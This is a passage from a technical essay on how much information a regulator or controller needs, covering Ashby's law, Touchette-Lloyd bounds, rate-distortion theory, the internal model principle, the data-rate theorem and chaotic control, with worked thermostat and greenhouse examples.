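| Actuator | 0 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.53 |
| Both, independently | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0.60 |

The outcome alone does not show whether the sensor or the actuator is faulty, but the two faults need different remedies. A better sensor would not help when the actuator is faulty, because the controller already has all the information there is. When the sensor is faulty, the controller already makes full use of the information it has, so only more information can help.

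Each loss sets its own lower limit on the outcome's entropy when B is zero. When both parts are faulty, H(E) is greater than either loss but smaller than their sum, because the two errors sometimes cancel. For this case, Touchette reports without proof that the entropy removed from a fair bit equals the information gathered multiplied by 1 minus the entropy of the actuator's errors. This rule is correct when only one part is faulty, but it does not hold in general. With both parts failing 10% of the time, it gives 0.531 × 0.531 = 0.282 bits, while the direct calculation gives 0.320 bits.

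### How strongly to respond to a noisy thermometer

Many real controllers respond in proportion to the error they measure. Let D now be the amount by which a room's temperature differs from its target, and suppose that D has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance P. The thermometer adds independent Gaussian noise with variance N. The heating and cooling system multiplies the reading by a number g, called the gain, and changes the temperature by that amount in the opposite direction:

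E = D − g(D + noise)

A fixed change shifts the distribution of temperatures without making it narrower, so B is again zero. The information in the reading is

I(D;R) = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

The obvious choice is g = 1, which corrects the whole of the measured error. The true error then cancels exactly, but the thermometer's error takes its place, and E has variance N. The entropy removed is ½ log₂(P/N), which is always less than the information gathered. Touchette and Lloyd show that the loss disappears with the gain

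g = P/(P + N)

For any gain g, the variance of E is (1 − g)²P + g²N. The first term is the part of the original error that the controller leaves in place, and the second is the noise that it adds. Their sum is smallest at g = P/(P + N), where it equals PN/(P + N). The entropy removed is then ½ log₂[(P + N)/N], which equals I(D;R), so η = 1.

The table shows what happens when the room's temperature starts with a standard deviation of 2 °C.

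| Thermometer error, standard deviation | Information, bits | Room after full correction | Entropy removed, bits | Best gain | Room with best gain | Entropy removed, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1.16 | 1 °C | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 °C | 1.16 |
| 2 °C | 0.5 | 2 °C | 0 | 0.5 | 1.41 °C | 0.5 |
| 4 °C | 0.16 | 4 °C | −1 | 0.2 | 1.79 °C | 0.16 |

With the worst thermometer, making the full correction it indicates doubles the spread of temperatures. The thermometer still provides some information, and a controller can use all of it by making only a fifth of that correction.

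The 90/10 bit had no such remedy, because one reading leaves a 98.8/1.2 distribution, the other leaves a 50/50 distribution, and no flip can make the two match. In the Gaussian case, by contrast, every reading leaves a bell curve of the same width, and only its centre varies. The best gain moves all these curves to the same place, so the outcome no longer depends on the reading, and the overall uncertainty is no greater than the uncertainty after a single reading. Full correction moves the curves too far and leaves them scattered.

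If the thermometer rounds instead of adding noise, the controller doesn't need to reduce its gain. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 16 degrees, and the thermometer shows only which of eight two-degree intervals it is in. The reading carries 3 bits. If the controller shifts the temperature by the difference between the target and the middle of the indicated interval, the final temperature is equally likely to be anywhere within one degree of the target. The range shrinks from 16 degrees to 2, which reduces the entropy by 3 bits. This equals the information in the reading, so this controller is also optimal.

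A good sensor cannot make up for a weak actuator. Touchette gives the example of a thermostat that can only halve the difference between the temperature and its target each hour. The temperature's entropy then falls by one bit an hour, even with a thermometer of unlimited precision.

### A game with five-bit strings

With a fair bit, or with Gaussian errors and the best gain, each bit of information removes one bit of entropy, but in the following guessing game the first few bits remove very little. A computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and a player then enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player aims to minimize the output's entropy.

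A player who knows nothing about the computer's string should enter any string except 00000, for example 11111. The output is 00000 in two cases out of 32, when the computer picked 00000 and when it picked 11111. This lowers the output's entropy from 5 bits to about 4.94. A player who can see the first digit copies it and fills in the rest with 1s. The guess is right for two of the 32 strings, 01111 and 11111, and each further digit the player sees doubles this number.

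| Digits seen | Strings guessed correctly | Output entropy, bits | Entropy removed, bits | Most the bound permits, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

A player who sees no digits can remove at most 1 bit of uncertainty. Entering 11111 produces the same output for 11111 and 00000, so if the computer picked only between those two strings, this entry would remove the whole bit. The bound is therefore 1 bit plus 1 bit for each digit seen.

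The first digit lowers the output entropy by less than a tenth of a bit, while the fifth lowers it by 2.83 bits. This doesn't violate the theorem, which limits the total entropy a controller can remove, not how much each additional bit contributes. Partial information has little value here because a wrong guess leaves the computer's string unchanged. Even with four digits, two candidates remain, so the guess is wrong half the time.

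An observer can also use a controller's results to infer the minimum information it has. Suppose the observer sees only that a player in the game has lowered the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. Subtracting the baseline from this reduction of 2.17 bits shows that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information. The player actually has 4 bits, so this estimate is far too low. The observer can get a better one by changing the starting distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the starting entropy is 4 bits, and a player who sees the first four digits always guesses correctly. The output entropy is then zero, and the observer can infer that the player has at least 3 bits.

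The observer can learn more from a stricter version of the game, in which the computer outputs a random string other than 00000 after a wrong guess, chosen from the 31 possibilities. No blind strategy can then lower the entropy from any starting distribution, so the baseline is zero. From a uniform start, the player who sees four digits reduces the entropy by 1.52 bits. When the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player removes all 4 bits, so the observer can infer that the player has at least 4 bits of information, which is the actual amount.

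## What changes when the aim is a particular outcome?

If a room stays at exactly 60 °C, its temperature has zero entropy, so by that measure the room is perfectly regulated, even though the heat would kill anyone inside. We have to define the desired outcome mathematically before we can work out how much a regulator must know to bring it about.

### Goals as target distributions

A goal can take the form of a probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose a grower wants a greenhouse to be at 20 °C for eighteen hours a day and at 15 °C for the other six. The goal q then gives 20 °C a probability of 75% and 15 °C a probability of 25%. If p is the distribution that the heating actually produces, the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far p is from q:

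KL(q‖p) = Σ q(e) log₂ [q(e) / p(e)]

For heating that produces each temperature half the time, the divergence is 0.75 log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 log₂ 0.5, or 0.189 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It equals the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes that follow q with a code designed for p.

The order of p and q matters because KL(q‖p) is infinite if the heating never produces a temperature that the goal includes, while KL(p‖q) is infinite if the heating produces one that the goal excludes.

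| Heating | H(E), bits | KL(goal‖actual), bits | KL(actual‖goal), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C and 15 °C, half the time each | 1 | 0.189 | 0.208 |
| 20 °C for six hours, 15 °C for eighteen | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Always 20 °C | 0 | infinite | 0.415 |
| Always 60 °C | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The goal has an entropy of 0.811 bits, the same as the heating in the second row, which has the proportions of the two temperatures swapped. Reducing the entropy below 0.811 bits would move the greenhouse away from the goal. Similarly, with some hands, good poker players raise, call and fold in set proportions, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing.

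Entropy also measures a distance of this kind, from the uniform distribution. With n possible outcomes, H(E) = log₂ n − KL(p‖uniform), so lowering the entropy means moving p further from uniform, no matter which outcomes become more likely.

A greenhouse that is cool for six hours around noon would also match the grower's goal. The grower can exclude this case by specifying a separate distribution for each state of the environment, q(e|d), with 20 °C by day and 15 °C in the middle of the night.

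### Utility as description length

Economists and decision theorists more often express aims as utilities. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, shows that the two forms are closely related. An efficient code gives short descriptions to common outcomes, much as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter E. If a code is optimal for a model m, an outcome e takes −log₂ m(e) bits to describe, so outcomes that are more likely under the model have shorter descriptions. The model can therefore represent an aim by assigning high probability to the desired outcomes. In Wentworth's example, the model assigns high probability to a finished house, so turning piles of timber into a house shortens the description.

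With finitely many outcomes, any utility function u can be turned into such a model by setting m(e) = 2^u(e) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description length of e is then log₂ Z − u(e), so the option with the highest average utility is also the one with the shortest average description. That average splits into two parts:

average description length = H(E) + KL(p‖m)

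The first part measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second measures how poorly it matches the model. Suppose a room has utility 0 at 20 °C, −1 at 15 °C and −10 at 60 °C. The model then gives these temperatures probabilities of about 67%, 33% and 0.07%.

| Heater | Average utility | Description length, bits | Entropy, bits | Mismatch, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 °C | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
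| 20 °C or 15 °C, half the time each | −0.5 | 1.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Always 60 °C | −10 | 10.59 | 0 | 10.59 |

Entropy alone cannot distinguish the first heater from the third. A reader's review of Wentworth's post raises a similar puzzle about the theory that people only try to predict the world: a dark room is highly predictable, yet people don't spend their lives in one.

Mismatch alone is not enough either, since it would favour the second heater even though the first has higher utility. Matching a model is therefore equivalent to maximising utility only when every option has the same entropy. Wentworth argues that this holds where physics prevents the entropy from falling. Describing the world in more detail can also make the entropies equal. If an outcome could depend on either a coin or a die, one can suppose that both are thrown every time and include both results in the description,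 whichever decides the outcome.

The sizes of the two parts depend on the scale of the utilities, so they have no meaning on their own. Doubling every utility changes no decision, but it lowers the first heater's mismatch from 0.59 to 0.32 bits.

### The least information for a given loss

Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon began as a theory of imperfect communication, connects an aim to the information it requires. Let ℓ(d,r) be the loss from response r in state d. The theory looks for the smallest I(D;R) among all regulators whose average loss is at most L:

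I_min(L) = min I(D;R), subject to Σ p(d) p(r|d) ℓ(d,r) ≤ L

In the simplest case, D is a fair bit, R is a guess and the loss is 1 for a wrong guess. Then L is the error rate, and a guesser who is allowed to be wrong 10% of the time needs at least 0.531 bits of information about D. Let W record whether the guess is wrong. Given R, D and W determine each other, so H(D|R) = H(W|R). This is at most H(W), which is 0.469 bits for a 10% error rate, so I(D;R) is at least 1 − 0.469. A guess reaches this minimum if its errors are equally likely for either value of D.

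| Error rate allowed | Information needed, bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.189 |
| 10% | 0.531 |
| 5% | 0.714 |
| 1% | 0.919 |
| 0% | 1 |

The minimum applies to the information in the response, but a regulator's sensor may gather more. For example, a device that reads the bit perfectly four times in five and otherwise tosses a coin is also wrong 10% of the time, but its sensor collects 0.8 bits per guess on average.

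Because the loss is an average, a regulator can mix strategies, which makes information more useful than it seemed in the game with five-bit strings. A player who sees three of the five digits in every round guesses the string correctly 25% of the time. A player who sees all five digits in 60% of rounds and none in the rest also sees an average of three digits per round, but guesses correctly 61% of the time. Mixing also constrains the shape of I_min in general, because each further bit lowers the smallest achievable loss by at most as much as the bit before it.

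If the temperature is Gaussian with variance P and the loss is the squared error, then I_min(L) = ½ log₂(P/L). Halving the standard deviation therefore takes at least one bit. The room thermostat with the best gain meets this limit exactly, so no other regulator could hold the room as steady with less information.

Economists use the same calculation in the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced to explain why people respond slowly or imprecisely to news that is freely available. Attention has a price, and people choose how much to buy. Suppose a correct guess about a fair bit is worth €1 and each bit of information costs λ euros. The best error rate ε satisfies

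log₂ [(1 − ε)/ε] = 1/λ

When information costs about 32 cents a bit, the best error rate is 10%. The guesser then earns 90 cents on average and spends 17 on information, leaving 73 cents. Perfect accuracy would leave 68 cents, and guessing blindly would leave 50. A 10% error rate can therefore result from a sensible choice rather than a fault.

### A bound for regulators that approach a goal

If utility replaces entropy in the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, the result has no information term. The theorem's baseline is the most that a blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution, including one with a single state. The average gain in utility is taken over pairs of states and actions, so it can't exceed the gain from the best pair. A blind controller achieves that gain if the system always starts in that pair's state and the controller always takes that pair's action. A sighted controller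 therefore never beats the baseline, however much it knows, and its success is not evidence that it knows anything.

In August 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail Research, a group that works on the theory of agents, proved a bound that avoids this problem by comparing regulators in the same environment. A regulator's loss is its average distance from the goal:

L = Σ p(d) KL(q(·|d) ‖ p(·|d))

Let L_blind be the smallest loss that any blind regulator can achieve with the same p(d). If L is finite, then

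L_blind − L ≤ I(D;R) + C√L

The proof compares the regulator with a "blurred" copy, which makes each response as often as the original does but ignores the environment.

1. In state d, the original's responses differ from the copy's by KL(p(r|d)‖p(r)). The average of this divergence over all the states is I(D;R).
2. The environment turns responses into outcomes, and this processing can't increase the divergence. The outcomes of the two regulators therefore differ by at most I(D;R) on average.
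3. If the original meets the goal exactly, its outcomes have the goal distribution, so the difference in step 2 is the copy's loss. The best blind regulator does at least as well as the copy, so L_blind ≤ I(D;R).
4. If the original misses the goal slightly, step 3 is only approximately true, and the term C√L covers the error.

The last step needs a correction because Kullback-Leibler divergences don't add up like ordinary distances. In nats, the units that go with natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits), the following value of C is large enough:

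C = √[½ Σ p(d) (ln p(d))²] + 2√2/e

The first part accounts for outcomes the regulator produces too rarely, and the second accounts for outcomes it produces too often. A sharper analysis could reduce C, but in general a correction of order √L is unavoidable.

The theorem also covers a baseline regulator that has partial information about the environment, such as the season. In that case, it limits what the other regulator's responses reveal about the environment beyond this information.

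### Rain, umbrellas and network faults

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a person can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. The goal is to go out every day, with an umbrella only if it rains. A blind regulator can do no better than toss a coin between the first two options, so L_blind is 0.693 nats, or 1 bit.

If a regulator succeeds 99% of the time in either kind of weather, its loss is 0.010 nats, C is 1.53 and the correction is 0.153 nats. Its choices must therefore carry at least 0.693 − 0.010 − 0.153 = 0.530 nats, or 0.76 bits, of information about the weather.

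The Touchette-Lloyd bound requires no information here. The weather has 1 bit of entropy and the regulator's success or failure has 0.081 bits, so the regulator removes 0.919 bits. Someone who always stays at home fails with certainty, which removes the whole bit without any information. The baseline, which is the reduction possible without information, is therefore 1 bit. This is more than the regulator achieved, because certain failure removes as much entropy as certain success.

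The difference is clearer with a perfect regulator, because the correction disappears when L is zero. Suppose a network service has six equally likely faults. A restart fixes two of them, and each of the other four has its own repair. An operator always chooses the right one of the five actions, and the outcome is whether the service runs.

The best blind operator restarts a third of the time and tries each of the other repairs a sixth of the time. The loss is log₂ 3 for the two faults that a restart cures and log₂ 6 for the rest, an average of 2.25 bits. The perfect operator's choices must carry at least that much information about the fault, and they carry exactly that much.

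The perfect operator removes log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. A blind operator who always makes a repair that cures only one fault removes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits when the fault is equally likely to be any of the other five, because the service stays down every time. The entropy bound therefore requires only the difference, 0.26 bits.

When several repairs cure the same fault, the best blind strategy is harder to find, but a simple iteration approaches it. Start by giving every response r the same probability t(r), then repeatedly replace t(r) with

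t(r) × Σ p(d) q(e|d) p(e|d,r) / p(e|d)

where the sum runs over states and outcomes, and p(e|d) is the chance of outcome e in state d under the current strategy. Responses that help more than average become more common. In the network example, the loss starts at 2.32 bits and the first round reaches the best strategy. In general, after n rounds the loss is within (log₂ k)/n bits of the minimum, where k is the number of responses. The method requires every desired outcome to be possible in every state. Unlike the entropy baseline, it doesn't involve a search over all starting distributions.

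The new bound is much weaker for mediocre regulators. If the person with the umbrella succeeds 90% of the time, the bound with the value of C above shows only that they need at least 0.13 bits, while the rate-distortion calculation gives the true minimum of 0.531 bits. Below a success rate of about 87%, the bound no longer shows that they need any information. Rate-distortion is therefore better when someone can carry out the minimisation, and the theorem is useful as a quick check on regulators that come very close to their goal.

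### How much can one observed bit unlock?

Wentworth conjectured that observing a given number of bits lets a system perform at most that many additional bits of "optimisation", then found a counterexample. In the conjecture, a system receives a randomly chosen goal, observes something about its environment and acts. Its bits of optimisation are the most information the outcome can carry about the goal, which measures how wide a range of goals the system can steer towards.

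Sometimes one bit of information does give one bit of control. Suppose a light is on exactly when a switch and a hidden coin disagree. Someone who can't see the coin has no control over whether the light is on, but someone who can see it can turn the light on or off at will.

Wentworth imagines an exception to this pattern, in which a line can carry a million bits, but only if the sender includes the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets through about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts and conveys an average of roughly a billionth of a bit per attempt. A sender who has observed the password conveys a million bits, so observing 50 bits increases the amount conveyed by about a million bits.

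A smaller lock lets us compare the measures. An operator enters a 20-digit binary setting and one check digit. If the check digit matches a hidden fair bit, the machine outputs the setting; otherwise it outputs only zeros. An operator who can't see the hidden bit matches it half the time and achieves about 10 bits of optimisation. One who can see it achieves 20 bits, so observing a single bit adds about 10 bits of optimisation.

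If the goal is a particular setting other than all zeros, a blind operator achieves it half the time, which is a loss of 1 bit, and a sighted operator always achieves it. Observing the bit therefore reduces the loss, measured as distance from this goal, by exactly 1 bit. It need not reduce the output's entropy, because a blind operator can already make the output perfectly predictable by always entering zeros.

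These answers are compatible because distance from a goal measures how reliably the operator achieves one aim, while Wentworth's measure counts how many different aims the operator can achieve. The operator already has the other digits of the setting, rather than getting them from the hidden bit, and the machine's builder made it possible for those digits to take effect.

One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's question expected that observing one bit would at most roughly double a system's optimisation, as it does in this lock. Doubling can't be a strict limit, because optimisation in the light example rises from zero bits to one. Some readers doubted that any general limit exists.

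### Knowing the rules as well as the state

A participant in the same discussion gave two real examples of a few bits with large effects: Maxwell's equations, which make electronics possible, and the choice of catalyst for making ammonia. The reply was that these are facts about the laws of nature rather than the present state of the world. I(D;R) measures only information about the state. A heater wired correctly and one wired backwards can share the same number of bits with the weather, but only the first follows the right rule for using them.

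*Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much information an optimal policy gives about the rules of its environment. The paper considers an environment with n states and m actions and assumes that all possible rules for moving between states are equally likely in advance. An observer then learns a policy, a fixed choice of action for each state, that is optimal for some reward. Harwood and colleagues prove that the policy gives exactly n log m bits of information about the environment for any reward that isn't constant.

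With four room temperatures and two heater settings, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. When all the rules are equally likely, each policy is equally likely to be the best one, so learning which one is best gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

An optimal policy reveals the same amount about its environment whether the goal is easy or hard. The worst possible policy reveals just as much, because it is optimal for the opposite reward. A heater that always uses the most harmful setting would reveal as much about how the room works as one that always uses the best.

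## How much must a regulator learn over time to hold a system steady?

The bounds so far mostly concern a single act of regulation, in which the regulator senses once and responds once. Most regulators act repeatedly, and many sense a disturbance only after it has pushed the outcome off target. An ordinary room thermostat, for example, has no outdoor sensor and responds only when the room is already too cold, so it must get its information about the environment from its own errors.

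### Sensing the cause or the error

In his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby distinguishes reacting to a threat from reacting to the disaster. A mouse that notices a cat can reach its hole before the cat strikes. A water bath with a thermostat cannot detect someone approaching with a cold flask, so its heater responds only once the water has begun to cool. Similarly, the body makes more red blood cells after a long lack of oxygen, not when someone decides to move to a high altitude.

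Ashby then raises a puzzle about regulators that sense only their errors. If the thermostat held the water at exactly the right temperature, its reading would never change, and it would receive no information about the disturbances it has to counter. Since such a regulator receives less information the better it regulates, Ashby concludes that it can succeed only in part.

Conant developed the distinction further in 1969. As Conant and Ashby summarise his result, an error-controlled regulator gets its information about D through the outcome, so some variation in the outcome must remain. A cause-controlled regulator senses D directly and can in principle hold the outcome perfectly constant. Their example is a cow's blood temperature. When the blood cools, a centre in the brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This reflex is error-controlled, because the blood has to cool first,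 and it is only a reserve. The main response is cause-controlled: nerves in the skin sense cold air, and the body produces more heat before the blood can cool. When icy air blows past a cow with a thermometer in its brain, the temperature there rises without falling first.

Conant and Ashby call error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", but it has advantages they leave out. A cause-controlled water bath would need separate sensors for cold flasks, sunlight and open doors, while a single thermometer in the water registers the effects of all three. A regulator that senses only causes also cannot detect that its response was too weak. The cow's reserve corrects for both causes it has no sensor for and responses that were too weak.

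### What memory adds

Ashby's puzzle assumes that a regulator can use only the information it is receiving now. A regulator with memory can also use what it learned from earlier errors.

Let D(t) be the effect of a disturbance on the indoor temperature at time t, after any buffering by the walls. Let R(t) be the heater's correction and E(t) = D(t) + R(t) the remaining error. Someone opens a window to one of four equally likely positions, which cool the room by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees, and leaves it there. The heater makes no correction at first, so the regulator can learn the position from the first error, which provides two bits of information. If the heater then adds the missing degrees at every later step, the error stays at zero. These later errors provide no new information, but the regulator needs only the two bits it already has.

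If someone later moves the window, an error appears for one step and the heater corrects it at the next. A constant error therefore still connects the regulator to its environment, since it shows that nothing has changed. Ashby gives a similar example of a telephone exchange selector that tries one line after another until it finds a free one. The selector detects only whether each line is engaged, yet always ends on a free line if there is one.

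The heater in this example has to be accurate. If it is 20% stronger than its rating, it overcorrects by a fifth, and a regulator that relies on the first error alone never puts this right. A safer rule is to adjust the correction a little at every step:

R(t+1) = R(t) − ½E(t)

At each step, the error halves with an accurate heater and falls to 40% of its previous value with the heater that is 20% too strong. In both cases the error approaches zero, because the regulator stops adjusting only when there is no error left. Engineers call a component that adds up errors in this way an integrator.

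In the 1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham generalised this idea in the internal model principle. If a linear controller removes the error in the long run for a whole class of disturbances, and still does so when the properties of the system change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. For constant disturbances, this copy is an integrator, which holds a constant value when its input is zero. For a disturbance that rises and falls every 24 hours, it is an oscillator with a 24-hour period.

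The internal model principle gives firmer support than the good regulator theorem to the idea that regulators need models, because it concerns a component inside the controller and not only the controller's responses. But the model can be very small. An integrator stores a single number and represents how the disturbance behaves over time, not the window or the weather that causes it. The principle also requires the controller to keep working when the system changes. Without that condition, the heater that remembers the first error would be enough.

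### The part that nobody can predict

Feedback can eventually cancel a disturbance that follows a fixed pattern, but some error must remain if the disturbance keeps changing unpredictably. The proof assumes that R(t) depends only on errors before time t.

1. Each earlier error was the sum of an earlier disturbance and an earlier response. Tracing these back to the start shows that R(t) depends only on the earlier disturbances and on the regulator's initial setting, which is independent of them.
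2. For someone who knows the initial setting and the earlier disturbances, R(t) is a known number. Adding a known number does not change uncertainty, so E(t) is exactly as uncertain as D(t).
3. Conditioning never raises entropy on average, so someone without this knowledge is at least as uncertain about E(t).

Therefore

H(E(t)) ≥ H(D(t) | D(1), …, D(t−1))

This bound resembles Ashby's law in the form H(E) ≥ H(D|R), with the whole history of the disturbance in place of the regulator's state. If the statistics stay the same over time, the right-hand side approaches the disturbance's entropy rate, which is the new uncertainty it adds at each step.

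Suppose someone moves the window to one of the other three positions on one step in a hundred. The position at a given moment still has two bits of entropy, but only 0.097 bits given its past positions. The heater that corrects each change one step later leaves an error with 0.105 bits of entropy. It therefore removes almost all the entropy that feedback can remove, although it never senses the window.

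Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, prove the same inequality for continuous disturbances. They also show that the error's entropy exceeds the limit by exactly the information that past disturbances and the initial setting give about the present error. This suggests that an engineer can test a controller by trying to predict its next error from earlier ones. If the engineer can predict it, a better controller could subtract the prediction.

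Fang and Zhu then turn the inequality into limits on the size of the error. If h is the differential entropy of the disturbance given its past, in bits, then

root-mean-square error ≥ 2^h / √(2πe)

largest possible error ≥ 2^h / 2

For example, suppose each day's disturbance is 0.9 times the previous day's plus a fresh Gaussian surprise with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Without control, the temperature has a standard deviation of 2.29 °C. A controller can reduce this to the first limit, 1 °C, by working out yesterday's disturbance and cancelling 0.9 times that amount, which leaves only the surprise.

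Delay makes the limit worse. The best the controller can achieve is 1.35 °C if its information is two days old, and 1.57 °C if three days old. Ashby described several ways organisms and societies shorten such delays. For example, nerve fibres develop sheaths that speed up signals, and merchants cable ahead so that a port can prepare for a ship with perishable cargo.

The limit on the largest error, 2.07 °C, is less useful in this example because a Gaussian surprise can be arbitrarily large, so no controller can guarantee any maximum. If the surprise is instead equally likely to be anywhere within 1 °C of zero, the limit is 1 °C and the same controller reaches it.

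Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, infer that the best controller for a Gaussian disturbance must be nonlinear unless mean-square error is the measure. The example shows that this does not follow. The surprise is symmetrical and most likely to be near zero, so any further adjustment would also increase the average absolute error. The linear controller is therefore already the best by that measure, even though it does not reach the bound.

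For mean-square error and a stable system with a stationary Gaussian disturbance, the bound matches the Kolmogorov-Szegő formula, which gives the smallest possible error in predicting the next value of a random process from its past. In this setting, regulating well amounts to predicting well. The proof does not restrict how the controller calculates its response, so it covers neural networks as well as conventional controllers, as Fang and Zhu point out.

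### The data-rate theorem

In the examples so far, a disturbance doesn't grow if nobody corrects it. A balanced broom is different, because a small lean becomes a large one. Let x(t) be the deviation from the target and u(t) the correction, with

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

If |a| is greater than 1, the deviation grows unless the controller intervenes. How much information does it need to keep x within bounds?

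If a = 2 and the controller knows only that x lies between −1 and 1, one bit giving the sign of x narrows the range to a width of 1. The system then doubles x, which restores the width to 2, and the controller can shift the range back to between −1 and 1. One bit per step is just enough to stop the uncertainty from growing. With two bits per step, the width halves each time, and with none it doubles.

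In terms of entropy, multiplying x by a adds log₂|a| bits to the uncertainty. A known correction adds nothing, and a message subtracts the information it carries about x. If h(t) is the controller's uncertainty about x before the message at time t, then

h(t+1) = h(t) + log₂|a| − (information received at time t)

Over a long period, h can stay bounded only if the average information per step is at least log₂|a|. This is the data-rate theorem, which several groups of control engineers proved around 2000. Exactly log₂|a| bits per step can be enough if nothing else disturbs the system. The channel must carry more to make the deviation shrink or to counter new disturbances.

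Suppose a new disturbance shifts x by up to 0.1 in either direction at every step. The table shows how closely a controller can hold x when a = 2.

| Bits per step | Largest deviation in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1 | grows by 0.1 at every step |
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.114 |
| unlimited | 0.1 |

The first bit prevents the exponential growth, and the rest improve accuracy, with rapidly diminishing returns. Engineers call this relation between bits and accuracy a rate-cost trade-off. *Rate-cost Trade-offs in H-infinity Control with Initial State Uncertainty* (2026) studies it for controllers designed for the worst disturbance, and *Rate-cost tradeoffs in continuous-time control with a biomolecular application* (2025) studies it for systems that change continuously.

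In a system with several variables, deviations can grow in some directions and shrink in others. The controller needs at least the sum of log₂|λ| bits per step, taken over every growth factor λ whose size is at least 1. If the factors are 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the minimum is 1 + 0.585 = 1.585 bits per step. The third direction needs no information, because deviations there die out on their own.

For a system that changes continuously, the requirement is measured in bits per second. For example, a person might balance a light one-metre stick, weighted at the top, by moving its lower end. A small lean grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.32 seconds, so the person needs at least 4.5 bits per second of information about the stick's position and motion. A 10-centimetre stick requires at least 14.3 bits per second, which helps explain why short sticks are harder to balance.

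Only new information counts towards these rates. If a thermometer takes a thousand readings per second, most of them repeat earlier ones, so adding up the information in each reading would greatly overstate the total. Touchette and Lloyd therefore count only what each reading adds to the controller's earlier history when they extend their one-step bound to continuous control. The rate at which uncertainty falls is then at most the rate achieved by control without new information plus the rate at which new information arrives.

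### Holding a chaotic system near one point

Touchette and Lloyd tested this kind of limit in simulations of the logistic map, a standard example of chaos:

x(n+1) = r·x(n)·(1 − x(n))

Here x lies between 0 and 1, and r is a setting that the controller can adjust slightly. If r is fixed and x is exactly (r − 1)/r, x stays there forever, but in the chaotic range any small deviation grows. In a method devised by Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, the controller waits until x comes close to this point and then changes r in proportion to the measured deviation. In one run, Touchette and Lloyd switched control on at step 50. When they switched it off at step 150, the chaotic motion returned at once.

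The Lyapunov exponent λ gives the average rate at which nearby states separate, so that a small interval widens by a factor of about e^λ per step. Suppose the sensor divides the scale into cells of width s, and the controlled states are spread evenly over a width w. Each reading then provides ln(w/s) nats. To keep the spread constant, this must be at least λ, so

w ≥ e^λ · s

Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 controlled trajectories for each setting and estimated w from the entropy of the final positions. They repeated this for four target points.

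| Target point | r | λ | Predicted minimum spread, in sensor cells | Stretching at the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7218 | 3.5950 | 0.1745 | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| 0.7284 | 3.6825 | 0.3461 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| 0.7356 | 3.7825 | 0.4088 | 1.51 | 1.78 |
| 0.7455 | 3.9290 | 0.5488 | 1.73 | 1.93 |

All the results lay above the predicted minimum, and most were close to it. Touchette and Lloyd attribute the gap to two approximations, that the controller uses a single value of r and that the positions are spread evenly. The last column suggests another reason. The exponent λ is an average over the whole chaotic motion, but a controlled state stays near the target, where the map stretches small intervals by a factor of r − 2. That factor is larger than e^λ at all four points, so the true minimum for a narrow spread is higher than predicted.

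When the sensor added Gaussian noise of variance N instead of rounding, the predicted minimum variance was (e^(2λ) − 1)N, and the actual variances were well above it. Part of the excess comes from correcting too strongly, as with the noisy room thermometer. In the linear system with a = 2, cancelling the whole measured deviation leaves a variance of 4N, while cancelling three quarters of it leaves 3N, the minimum.

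### Unreliable channels and poor sensors

The data-rate theorem assumes that every message arrives intact. If the channel is unreliable, the average rate alone does not determine whether control is possible.

Suppose again that a = 2, and that each message gives the exact value of x but 30% of messages are lost. The average rate is unlimited. When a message arrives, the controller cancels the deviation. When a message is lost, the deviation doubles and its square quadruples. Apart from new disturbances, the mean-square deviation is therefore multiplied by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 at every step, so it grows without limit. If only 20% of messages are lost, the factor is 0.8 and the mean-square deviation stays bounded.

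Long runs of losses are rare, but the deviation grows so much during them that they dominate the average. The result also depends on how heavily the average weights large errors. The mean absolute deviation is multiplied by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the system with 30% losses is stable by that measure.

Anant Sahai and Sanjoy Mitter introduced anytime capacity to deal with this problem. It is the highest rate at which a channel can carry bits while the chance of misreading any given bit falls at a specified exponential rate as time passes. The faster the system grows, and the more heavily large errors count, the faster this chance must fall. Ordinary capacity only requires errors to become rare eventually, which may be too late to catch a falling broom.

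Information can also be lost before it reaches a channel. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, extend the data-rate theorem to sensors that are noisy, distorted or limited in range. They measure what a sensor provides by its directed information, the sum over time of

I(x(t); y(t) | earlier readings)

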